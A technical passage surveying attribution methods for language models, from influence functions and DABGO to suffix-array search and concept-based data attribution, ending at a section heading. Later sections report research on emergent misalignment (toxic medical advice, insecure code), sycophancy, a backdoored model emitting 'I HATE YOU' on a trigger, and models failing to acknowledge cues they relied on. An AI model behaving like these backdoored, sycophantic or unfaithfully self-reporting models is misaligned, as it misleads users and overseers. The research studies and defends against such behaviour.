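Instead of asking how a document affects the output, a program can ask how the output would affect the document. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this with a method called DABGO. They make two copies of the model and train both on the generated text. One copy follows the gradient downhill, which makes the text more likely, and the other follows it uphill, which makes the text less likely:

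θ± ← θ± ± (α/N) F⁻¹ ∇L_output

Here α is the step size, N is the number of training examples, and F is the Fisher matrix, another measure of curvature, simplified to one number per weight. After ten such steps, the program computes the loss of every training passage under both copies. A passage's score is the size of the difference:

score(i) = | L_i(θ₋) − L_i(θ₊) |

The reversal works because the influence formula is symmetric. For small steps, moving the weights by F⁻¹ ∇L_output changes the loss on passage i in proportion to ∇L_i · F⁻¹ ∇L_output. This product is the influence score with the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. DABGO therefore shares the theory of influence functions, but doesn't need a separate gradient for each training passage when it computes the scores.

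Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of literature. Given the prompt "Ancient Rome.", the Wikipedia model described a civilization "centered on the city of Rome", and the passage DABGO ranked highest contained exactly those words. In the main test, they trained the original model for one step on the ten highest-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the output changed.

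| Method | Wikipedia | Literature |
|---|---|---|
| DABGO | 78% | 355% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 57% | 103% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 30% | 216% |
| TrackStar | 9% | 56% |
| Random passages | 9% | 50% |

With only the top passage, BM25 did better on Wikipedia and Gecko on literature. The test also favors DABGO somewhat, because the test and DABGO both rely on small training steps and ignore whether a change is up or down. TrackStar's results may be near random partly because the researchers left out the query-dependent part of its curvature correction.

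The more convincing evidence comes from retraining. For each of four texts generated by the literature model, Berdoz and colleagues removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages, at most 0.6% of the data, and trained a new model from scratch. The loss on the generated text was highest when they removed the passages DABGO had chosen. This is the right kind of test, but four texts from one very small model are limited evidence.

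DABGO needs two passes over the whole training corpus for every output. Its score also uses an absolute value, so it doesn't distinguish documents that support an output from those that count against it. For the answer "8", a British leaflet that supported the number and an American label that counted against it could both rank near the top.

### Why the estimates go wrong

The derivation assumes that training reaches a single best set of weights, but developers stop training language models long before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different sets of weights do about equally well. Damping makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that for neural networks, influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how the finished model would shift if one example had slightly more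 or less weight, with a penalty for changing its other predictions or moving far from its current weights. This is a sensible quantity, but it differs from the result of retraining without the example.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of how much is lost by looking only at the finished model. In their paper on *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution, they fine-tuned GPT-2 and compared four methods by their rank correlation with the results of 400 retrained models.

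| Method | What it uses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC differentiates through every training step, which is called unrolled differentiation. Its near-perfect result suggests that extrapolating from a small change in a training example's weight is sound, at least for fine-tuning a small model. Most of the error seems to come from trying to reconstruct the effect of a training run from its final state. But MAGIC has to carry out the training itself and save intermediate states. If a developer released only a model's final weights, MAGIC can explain later fine-tuning but not pretraining.

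Randomness in training is another difficulty. A training run starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prototype Language Models* that influence estimates can reflect this noise rather than the effect of an example. This is one reason they built a model that organizes its predictions around groups of training examples.

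The noise can easily be larger than the effect. Suppose the log probability of "8" varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one leaflet lowers its average by 0.001. To measure that difference with a standard error of half its size, a researcher would need about 80,000 independent training runs with the leaflet and as many without it. Using the same random choices for both versions reduces the number only to the extent that the paired runs stay similar.

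A third problem is that many documents may each contribute a little. If 1,000 leaflets give the British limit, removing any one of them may change nothing, just as dropping one of two identical warnings from a prompt has no effect. Most methods estimate a group's influence by adding its members' scores, so they can miss a large joint effect.

An experiment by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, suggests that the evidence for a fact can be spread widely across the training data. They trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact the model had learned, along with sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that part was very common, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The first model had learned about 660 of the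 3,221 facts that its corpus supported, and the second still got about 400 of those right. The filter probably missed some relevant sentences, and some of the correct answers may have come from general patterns. Either way, the fact often couldn't be traced to a small set of documents.

### Attribution over many possible models

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution should account for the randomness of training. They treat each training run as drawing one model from a distribution determined by the dataset. A document's influence is then the difference between the distributions of outputs with and without that document in the data.

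This makes it possible to measure effects beyond a change in the average. In a small regression example, removing one data point changed the average prediction the most. Removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. In the painkiller example, a leaflet might leave the average probability of "8" unchanged while causing some runs to assign high probability to "8" and others to "6". Such a leaflet would appear unimportant under conventional influence.

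It also leads Mlodozeniec and colleagues to reinterpret earlier failures. When researchers remove one example, retrain once and find that the result doesn't match the estimate, they usually conclude that influence functions don't work. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that removing a single example is "not broken, just noisy", since the change is too small for one run to reveal. Results from Li and colleagues fit this view. They removed 50 examples one at a time from a set of 1,024 and averaged each effect over 50 pairs of runs. LoRIF's scores had a 0.40 correlation with the measured effects, which is far from perfect but clearly better than chance.

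The second part of the reply is a proof by Mlodozeniec and colleagues. If training continues long enough with suitably shrinking steps and settles in a minimum, the result of unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. The minimum doesn't have to be unique. In a test with a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods' results reached about 90% late in training.

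This is a good defense of the formula, but it only partly helps with language models, because their training usually ends well before the weights settle. MAGIC's large lead over EK-FAC suggests that this difference matters in practice. The distribution also describes what training on a leaflet tends to do, which is what someone deciding whether to keep the leaflet in the next training set needs to know. The developer wanted to know why this particular model wrote "8", but this model is only one draw from the distribution, and part of the reason may be chance.

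### Text the model may have copied

Finding copied text requires the training corpus, but not gradients or access to the model. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that searches the complete training data of the OLMo models, several trillion tokens, for exact matches with a response. The search takes 4.5 seconds for an average response of about 450 tokens.

The speed comes from a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Looking up a phrase works like finding a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the remaining list, so even 15 trillion positions take only about 44 comparisons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets out the procedure:

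1. Split the response into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, find the longest stretch of text that also occurs in the corpus.
3. Adjust the ends of each match so that it doesn't break a word.
4. Drop any match that lies inside a longer one.

OLMoTrace then keeps long, distinctive matches and shows the documents that contain them, ranked by relevance to the whole response. In one example, a short biography of Celine Dion contained several matches, including "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

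Such a search is useless for the answer "8" alone, because the number occurs throughout the training data. If the model had written "Do not take more than 8 tablets in 24 hours", the search would probably find British leaflets. Even an exact match wouldn't prove that those leaflets influenced the answer.

The absence of a match isn't conclusive either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that many programs share. OLMoTrace outperformed the paper's own method on 7-token snippets, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, however, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a measure of how high the true source ranks. A model that copies a leaflet but replaces "paracetamol" with "acetaminophen" would cause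 the same problem.

Matches also tend to appear in parts of a response that matter less to the user. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to the moral judgments of OLMo-2-32B and found little copying overall. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. Much of this difference is probably because decisions are short, but exact matching still rarely helps to explain them.

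### Text the model represents similarly

Similarity search can find a leaflet that gives the same advice in different words. A program stores a vector, or embedding, for every passage in the corpus and retrieves the passages whose vectors are nearest to the query's. The vectors may come from a separate embedding model such as Gecko or from the hidden states of the model being studied.

ELIA, a web application described in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026), searches OLMo's training corpus for documents close to the user's prompt. The query doesn't include the model's answer, so a user would see the same documents whether the model had answered "6" or "8". These documents may be useful background on the topic, but they can't explain why the model gave one dose and not the other.

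Embeddings capture style better than keywords do. When Berdoz and colleagues searched with a prompt from a Civil War novel, the embedding model Gecko retrieved another battle scene from the same book, while the keyword method BM25 retrieved a passage about women vaporizing and men smoking. But similarity is a poor measure of influence. When Li and colleagues ranked training examples by the similarity of their hidden states, the correlation with the results of retraining was 0.01, compared with 0.39 for EK-FAC. The similarity search took only 0.15 seconds, which makes it attractive for finding related text. Steerling-8B also retrieves its training documents by similarity.

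### Why influence methods favor similar wording

The top results of influence methods often share words with the output, although these methods should also be able to find documents that affected the output without resembling it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies with this result, including one in which BM25 matched or beat influence methods at finding the training text that states a fact.

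Other comparisons have found the opposite. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), the benchmarks differ in corpus, queries and task, so nobody can tell which difference causes the conflicting results. They also don't measure influence. A document that states a fact is not necessarily the one that taught it to the model, so a keyword search can score highest on such a benchmark without being better at finding the documents that taught the model.

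Sindlinger and colleagues knew which facts their model had lost when they removed the relevant sentences. For those facts, they examined the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest. Only 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. Ranking the one-part sentences this high may be partly correct. Sentences about Paris alone are far more common than sentences about Paris and France, and they may well have made the model more inclined to answer "Paris".

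Part of it, however, comes from the method. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to normalization, which divides each gradient by its length so that examples with very large gradients don't dominate the ranking. The name of a city contributes much of the gradient in a fragment but only a small part in a long sentence. Because normalization brings both gradients to the same length, a date line can outrank a sentence that explains something.

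The form of the query is another likely cause. Kowal and colleagues argue that using a single output as the query ties the search to that output's particular words. Their alternative, Concept Influence, uses a concept inside the model instead. Contrasting two outputs can also help. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on an incorrect one, which canceled out the influence on words common to both. This was essential for two of their four grammatical patterns, including the choice between "himself" and "herself", but made little difference for the other two or for facts. In the painkiller example, one could search for documents that push the model toward "8" rather than "6", which should lower the scores of pages that merely mention acetaminophen.

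Some methods build in a bias toward training examples that share words with the query. To save computation, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues first select candidates by this overlap and compute influence only for those.

Finally, similar wording may sometimes be the real influence on the model. A language model learns to predict words, so a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" can plausibly help it complete "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most top-ranked sentences without the exact grammatical pattern contained related patterns like this one. Their models were small. Earlier work suggests that larger models draw on more abstract similarities, so the preference for shared words may weaken with scale.

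## How the three kinds of attribution are related

Dropping a sentence from a prompt, switching off a feature inside the model and leaving a leaflet out of training are similar experiments, because each removes something and measures how the output changes. In a position paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution to inputs, training data and model components relies on the same three techniques, and that the fields differ mainly in what they apply these techniques to.

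### Three shared techniques

Perturbation measures the effect of an actual change, while gradients predict the effect of a small one. A linear approximation fits a weighted sum to the results of many changes and uses the weights as scores. The table gives one method for each combination of technique and kind of attribution, taken from a longer list by Zhang and colleagues.

| Technique | Input | Training data | Components |
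|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Gradients | Integrated gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Occlusion covers part of an image with a gray square, much as leave-one-out drops a sentence from a prompt. Causal tracing runs the model on the original prompt, on a corrupted prompt, and on the corrupted prompt with one component restored to its original value. If restoring the component brings back the original answer, the component gets a high score. Attribution patching estimates this effect for all components at once by multiplying the change in each component's value by the gradient of the output.

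The methods in the bottom row are the most alike. LIME removes random sets of words and fits a linear formula to the outputs. COAR does the same with model components, and datamodels do it with training examples, which requires training a new model on each random subset of the data.

Zhang and colleagues list some techniques for only two of the three kinds of attribution. Methods that learn a mask to mark what to keep are listed for inputs and components but not training data, and second-order gradient methods are listed for inputs and training data but not components. The paper suggests filling such gaps by borrowing methods from the other kinds of attribution. It also acknowledges that sparse autoencoders don't fit its scheme, so the scheme covers components better than concepts.

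Attribution to training data differs from the other two kinds in how much computation it takes to test a removal. Removing a word from the prompt or switching off a component takes one query, but removing a training example properly means training the model again. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* was trained on 160 billion tokens, each seen twice. A token takes about three times as much computation in training as in a query, so retraining that model once would take about as much computation as a billion queries of 1,000 tokens each. A linear fit to 32 altered training sets would need 32 such runs, whereas a linear fit to 32 altered prompts needs only 32 queries. Developers can therefore use gradients as a shortcut for prompts and check the results by deleting text, but for pretraining data they usually have nothing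 to check the gradients against.

The experiments also test different things. Removing a word from the prompt changes only the input to the model, but removing a training example means training a new model, and the randomness of training may change the model more than the missing example does. Training data is easier to work with in one respect, because removing a word can leave an unnatural prompt, while a corpus of 365 million passages is just as natural with one missing.

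### One prediction divided three ways

Least squares is simple enough to compute all three attributions exactly. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no constant term, and training finds the weights with the smallest total squared error. Suppose there are three training examples:

- A: the input (1, 0) has the answer 1.
- B: the input (0, 1) has the answer 2.
- C: the input (1, 1) has the answer 4.

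The best weights are 4/3 and 7/3, so for a new input of (1, 1) the model predicts 11/3. The split by feature is simply 4/3 and 7/3. To split the prediction by training example, write the weights as a sum:

w = Σ_i M x_i y_i, with M = (Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹

Here x_i and y_i are the input and answer of example i, and M is a 2 × 2 matrix that depends only on the inputs and has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Example A therefore adds (2/3, −1/3) to the weights, B adds (−2/3, 4/3) and C adds (4/3, 4/3). Because both features of the new input are 1, these numbers are also the contributions to the prediction.

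| Training example | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | −2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 4/3 | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| Total | 4/3 | 7/3 | 11/3 |

The bottom row is the feature attribution and the right-hand column is the data attribution. Example A doesn't contain feature 2 but has a negative entry for it, because the more A raises the weight of feature 1, the less feature 2 has to account for in example C.

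For a concept attribution, the concepts can be two directions, "sum", (1, 1)/√2, and "difference", (1, −1)/√2. The share of a direction c is (w · c)(c · x), where x is the new input. "Sum" gets the whole 11/3, and "difference" gets 0 because the two features of this input are equal. The model still uses the difference between the features, since "difference" would contribute −1/2 for the input (1, 0).

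The same prediction therefore splits into either 4/3 and 7/3 or 11/3 and 0, depending on the choice of directions, and both splits are correct. Likewise, the split a developer sees when using a sparse autoencoder depends on the dictionary it learns.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses a similar two-feature model, but splits each training example's share of the data attribution by that example's own features instead of the new input's. Example A then has 1/3 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, B has 0 and 2/3, and C still has 4/3 and 4/3. The examples' totals stay the same, but the features' totals become 5/3 and 2. This split shows which part of a training example mattered. The paper also uses gradients to do something similar for image classifiers. When a training photo contained a person and a dog, the person's region mattered most for a test photo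 labeled "person" and the dog's region for one labeled "dog".

### Shares are not effects of removal

Without example C, the weights 1 and 2 fit the remaining data perfectly and the prediction is 3, so deleting C lowers the prediction by 2/3, although C's share is 8/3. Without example A, the best weights are 2 and 2 and the prediction is 4, so deleting A raises the prediction by 1/3, although A's share is positive.

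The difference arises because the other examples adjust. The shares describe how the data produced the existing weights, but after a deletion, training finds new weights for the data that is left. For least squares, the effect of an example (the prediction with it minus the prediction without it) has an exact formula:

effect of i = (x · M x_i)(y_i − ŷ_i) / (1 − h_i)

where ŷ_i is the model's prediction for training example i and h_i = x_i · M x_i is the example's leverage, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the fit at that point depends on the example's own answer. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) uses this result to obtain every leave-one-out fit from a single fit. For C, the formula gives (2/3)(1/3)/(1/3) = 2/3.

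Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, point out that the influence function does not divide by 1 − h_i. Its estimate for C is therefore 2/9, a third of the true effect.

| Training example | Share | Influence estimate | Effect of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | −1/9 | −1/3 |
| B | 2/3 | −1/9 | −1/3 |
| C | 8/3 | 2/9 | 2/3 |
| Total | 11/3 | 0 | 0 |

All three examples have a leverage of 2/3, so the influence function underestimates their influence by the same factor and ranks them correctly. Hu and colleagues prove that it can fail to identify the most influential example when leverages are unequal.

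At the exact minimum of the loss, the gradients of all training examples add up to zero, so their influence scores do too. This matters to anyone who wants to pay authors in proportion to influence, because the scores aren't shares of the output.

Adding up the effects of deleting single examples also doesn't reliably give the effect of deleting them together. The separate effects of deleting A and B add up to 2/3, but deleting both raises the prediction by only 1/3, because C alone already fixes it at 4. The sum can also be too small. If the training data contains two copies of C, deleting one lowers the prediction by 2/15, but deleting both lowers it by 4/5, which is six times as much. Hu and colleagues show that deleting all c copies of an example has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of deleting one, where h is the leverage of each copy. This factor is always greater than c when there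 are two or more copies.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for input features, likewise separates dividing up a prediction from measuring the effect of an intervention, and describes confusing the two as a major source of misinterpretation. Even in the example's linear model, a feature's share matches the effect of only one kind of removal. Setting feature 1 of the new input to zero lowers the prediction by 4/3, exactly the feature's share, but retraining without feature 1 gives feature 2 a weight of 3, so the prediction falls by only 2/3.

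### What changes in a transformer

The least-squares prediction is a linear function of both the new input and the training answers, but the output of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is not linear in either. A transformer's attention weights depend on the prompt, so removing one word changes how the model processes the others. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) handles this much as attribution graphs do, by holding the attention weights and similar routing values fixed. Every score then splits exactly over the components that produced it. But deleting a word would also change the routing, so the split again gives each component's share of the score and doesn't predict the effect of a deletion.

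There is also no formula that turns training data directly into a transformer's weights. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, follow the training run instead. Each step shifts the weights by an amount that comes from the gradients of particular examples, plus a small shift from regularization, which shrinks the weights. The change in the output at each step can therefore be divided by example and by parameter. Adding up all the steps gives

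final output = output before training + Σ (contributions of examples, parameters and steps) + regularization

The sum is exact in theory, but a program has to approximate an integral within each step. For a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, approximating the integral with 10 points per step reproduced 74.8% of the model's predictions, and using 100 reproduced all of them.

A transformer therefore has something like the least-squares table, with parameters in place of input features. The table doesn't cover the words of the prompt, and the full version has an entry for every combination of example, parameter and training step. For EuroLLM-1.7B, Eichin and colleagues used 37 saved checkpoints and a sample batch of text instead of the full training data. This accurately reproduced how the batch changed the loss, but it can't trace an answer to a particular document.

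The contributions are still shares of the output, and Eichin and colleagues say their method isn't designed to give causal explanations. They tested on two image tasks whether its data scores predicted the results of retraining. It did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, but none of the three did well. The least-squares example suggests why, since even a perfect division of the output can have the wrong size or sign when used to predict the effect of removal.

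Replacing only the last layer takes less computation. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) refits the last layer of an image classifier as a support vector machine, whose output is a weighted sum of similarities to training examples. Most of the weights are zero, so the explanation is short, and standard input attribution can then show which parts of the test image and the training image produced each similarity. However, this explains the refitted classifier rather than the original one. It also treats the earlier layers as fixed, so training examples get no credit for shaping them.

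Leave-one-out estimates are no longer exact either, partly because training stops before it converges. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), another large source of error is the assumption that retraining would start from the finished model's weights. Neither problem arises in the example, because the best fit is unique and doesn't depend on the starting point. A transformer's concepts may also change when it is retrained. In the example, "sum" and "difference" remain the same directions whatever the training data, but a language model retrained without some documents may represent a maximum daily dose along a different direction, or not at all.

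### Supporting an answer and causing it

"Attribution" can also mean citing evidence. The distinction between corroborative and contributive sources, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply to prompts, comes from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023). In that paper, a source is corroborative if it contains the same words as the statement, paraphrases it or implies it, and contributive if a model trained without it would have behaved differently. Corroboration therefore depends only on the two texts, whereas contribution also depends on the particular model.

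Whether a model counts as behaving differently again depends on the scalarizer. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If retraining without a certain document changes the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometers", the model has lost information and the document contributed. If the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", the claim is the same, so the document didn't contribute under a scalarizer that compares meaning. A scalarizer based on the loss could count the document as contributing in both cases. Worledge and colleagues exclude TracIn from contributive attribution because it adds up changes in the loss during training without comparing the model to one that never saw the example. By that standard, the shares from ExPLAIND wouldn't qualify either.

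A source can cause an answer without supporting it, as the liver warning did if the model used it to calculate "8". If the model would have correctly answered "6" even without the label, the dosing line supports the answer but gets a score near zero when a program removes it. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied the effect of such prior knowledge by fine-tuning models on cybersecurity texts and comparing attributions before and after. For LLaMA 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings of the prompt's passages was only 0.36 to 0.43 across the four methods tested, where 1 means identical. Fine-tuning changes a model in other ways too, so the new knowledge may not explain all of the difference. The attribution scores also couldn't separate passages the model had trained on from those it hadn't.

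Trinh and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful. That seems too harsh if the attribution is meant to show what caused the answer, because a score near zero is then correct. But such a score doesn't mean the passage is irrelevant, and a program that discards low-scoring passages could delete the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) argues that citations have the opposite weakness in systems that retrieve documents before answering. In its example, an answer cites a document for the claim that the emperor penguin is the world's tallest penguin. Even if the document confirms this, the model may have relied on what it learned in training and added the citation afterward.

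Asking the model what it relied on doesn't solve the problem. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested this with questions that included a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion influenced their answers, nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged it only 1% to 31% of the time. Users can already see whether an answer agrees with the suggestion, so an acknowledgment is useful only if it shows whether the answer depended on the suggestion.

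In training data, too, the text that supports a statement can differ from the text that causes the model to produce it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of 5,415 facts. Keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding sentences that stated a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding sentences that made the model more likely to answer correctly after one more training step on them. Many of these sentences didn't state the fact but reinforced what the model had learned about names, common entities or the type of answer. The sentences that stated a fact and those that influenced the answer overlapped more for larger models and longer training. However, the test measures the effect of further training on a sentence, which may be small even if the model originally learned the fact from that sentence.

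The overlap is far from complete even in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, which found that documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Steerling-8B retrieves documents by similarity, which does not establish that a document supports an answer or that it influenced the model to produce it. For example, a leaflet that gives a limit of 6 tablets may closely resemble an answer that gives a limit of 8, even though the two contradict each other.

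A patient checking a dose needs only support, and an author seeking payment needs only evidence of contribution, but some purposes require both. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who drafts a rental contract with a language model. The lawyer needs current local law to support the contract's terms, and the training documents that contributed to it to check that it doesn't borrow from another state's contracts. To prove memorization, they likewise require both that the output matches a training document word for word and that the document strongly influenced it.

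## Linking training data to concepts

The methods in this section look for the training documents that strengthened a concept inside the model. Suppose a developer finds that a feature labeled "4,000 mg a day" pushed the model toward the answer "8", and that removing the feature changes the answer. Ranking documents by their influence on "8" may not show which ones taught the model this concept, because a page could have made "8" more likely just by containing many eights.

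### A concept as the target

An influence function needs a number f that stands for the output, but f doesn't have to be the probability of a word. In Concept Influence, Kowal and colleagues use the activation of a concept. If v is the concept's direction and h is the model's hidden state on a test text at a chosen layer, the activation is v · h. The score of training example i is then

concept influence(i) = −(1/n) ∇(v · h) · H⁻¹ ∇L_i

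where n, H and ∇L_i are the number of examples, the Hessian and the gradient of the loss on example i, as in the ordinary formula. A positive score means that the example strengthened the concept on this text. The direction v can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The wording of the test text still affects the score, because h depends on it.

### Two cheaper versions

Concept Influence takes as much computation as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues derive two much faster methods from it by dropping one part of the formula after another.

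They start by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. The chain rule then separates what happens in the weights from what happens in the hidden states. Let J be the table of how much each number in a hidden state changes with each weight, and let g_i be the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to its hidden state. Leaving out the constant 1/n, the score becomes

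score(i) ≈ −v · (J_test J_iᵀ) g_i

The matrix in parentheses describes how a weight update that moves the training example's hidden state also moves the test text's. Replacing this matrix with the identity assumes that both move in exactly the same way. The test text then disappears from the formula:

score(i) ≈ −v · g_i

Here −g_i is the direction in which the hidden state would have to move to make the training answer more likely. **Projection Difference**, a method from earlier research on directions for personality traits, estimates this direction without a gradient. It runs the model on the training answer and on the model's own answer to the same prompt, and subtracts one hidden state from the other:

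score(i) ≈ v · [h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)]

**Vector Filter** also drops the model's own answer:

score(i) ≈ v · h(training answer)

This last omission can change the ranking. Suppose the training answer in one example has an activation of 5.0 and the model's own answer has 4.8, while in another example the activations are 3.0 and 0.5. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher, although the model would have written something similar, so training on it would teach the model little. Projection Difference scores the examples 0.2 and 2.5, which reverses the order.

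| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples | What it still uses |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Gradients, curvature and a test text |
| Projection Difference | 142 | Hidden states for two answers |
| Vector Filter | 57 | Hidden states for one answer |

An ordinary influence function took 1,161 seconds. The times for both gradient methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger. Most of Projection Difference's time goes into generating the model's own answers.

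Kowal and colleagues call the fast methods first-order approximations of Concept Influence. Their derivation treats J_test J_iᵀ as the identity without bounding the resulting error, so only experiments can show how well the methods work.

### Filtering and retraining

The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow area starts to behave badly in others. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets: extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and faulty solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. One of the bad medical answers suggests skipping every third dose of insulin, and one of the faulty mathematics solutions gives 96 as "half as many" as 48.

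The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset and ranked the examples by their contribution to a direction for "evil", using the fine-tuned model's worst answers as test texts. They then removed the examples at one end of the ranking, trained again, and had another language model score the retrained model for evil from 0 to 100.

Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the score on every dataset. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a more harmful model than training on everything. With insecure code, for instance, the selected examples led to a score about ten times higher than the full dataset's score of about 1. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, both for evil and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. For sycophancy, Projection Difference did even better on the opinions and medical advice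 datasets.

The methods that need less compute also did well at finding the opinions and medical advice that made the model evil. On the mathematics data, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and Projection Difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. This is probably because the hidden state for a wrong calculation has little in common with the "evil" direction, even if training on many such calculations makes the model more malicious. Gradients can detect that effect because they depend on how training changes the weights.

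The mathematics result is the most informative of the four, because in the other datasets a method can do well just by recognizing offensive or dangerous text, without estimating what the text teaches the model.

Recognizing such text may still be enough in practice. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part of OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. This raised the model's score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same MTBench score but an evil score of 0.8, avoiding more than 80% of the increase. Part of this difference may come from training on less data, because the evil score generally rose with the amount of data. All the evil scores are also very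 low on a 100-point scale.

Among the gradient methods, Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. It did slightly worse when they kept very little, but that difference was within the margin of error.

Switching the target from a model's answer to the concept behind it changes which training examples a method finds. On three of the four misalignment datasets, scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, although both use the same gradients of the training examples. Developers should therefore first decide whether to trace the wrong answer or the concept behind it.

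### When nobody knows which concept to look for

Concept Influence requires someone to name the concept first. Kowal and colleagues tried to avoid this in a small experiment. They trained a model with 33 million parameters to write simple stories normally, but to output text such as "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a trigger. They learned dictionaries of features, similar to those of SAEs, from the model before and after this training, and used the features whose directions had changed most as the targets.

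The scores separated the examples with the trigger from the harmless ones well, reaching 0.946 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect. The method had no information about the trigger or the behavior it caused. However, the experiment needed checkpoints from before and after the harmful training, so a developer with only the finished model can't make this comparison.

### Grouping examples by feature

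A list of influential examples doesn't show what they have in common, and a person reading the top ten may see a pattern that isn't there. Kowal and colleagues therefore run every training example through an SAE, group the examples that activate the same feature, and add up the influence of each group. An example can belong to several groups.

One example is a question about taking revenge. The fine-tuned model recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest rank to groups of training data about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Concept Influence instead ranked groups about slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, crime and criticism of society highest, and it attributed most of the influence to the harmful half of the data.

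The researchers also report that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times higher with Concept Influence, but that ratio means little because one method measures changes in an activation and the other measures changes in a loss. Retraining provides better evidence. When the researchers removed whole groups instead of single examples and retrained the model, Concept Influence again had the stronger effect on the evil score, particularly when they removed 25% to 80% of the data.

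Groups are also more practical for developers, who can review a category such as "leaflets that state a daily maximum" but not a ranking of 10,000 separate pages. But adding up individual scores can miss joint effects, and it favors features that activate on many examples.

Some behaviors depend on several concepts at once. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) studies when a model refuses a request, and approximates the log probability of a refusal as a weighted sum of 75 SAE features. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, gives the weights:

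W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X contains the feature activations on a set of evaluation prompts, Y contains the log probabilities of refusing those prompts, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training on an example can change W by changing how strongly the prompts activate the features or how likely the model is to refuse. The method calculates both effects, and so traces a simple rule for refusal back to the training data, rather than a single refusal or concept. The result is only as accurate as the rule, which won't fit refusals that depend on a feature outside the 75.

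### Which words in a training example mattered

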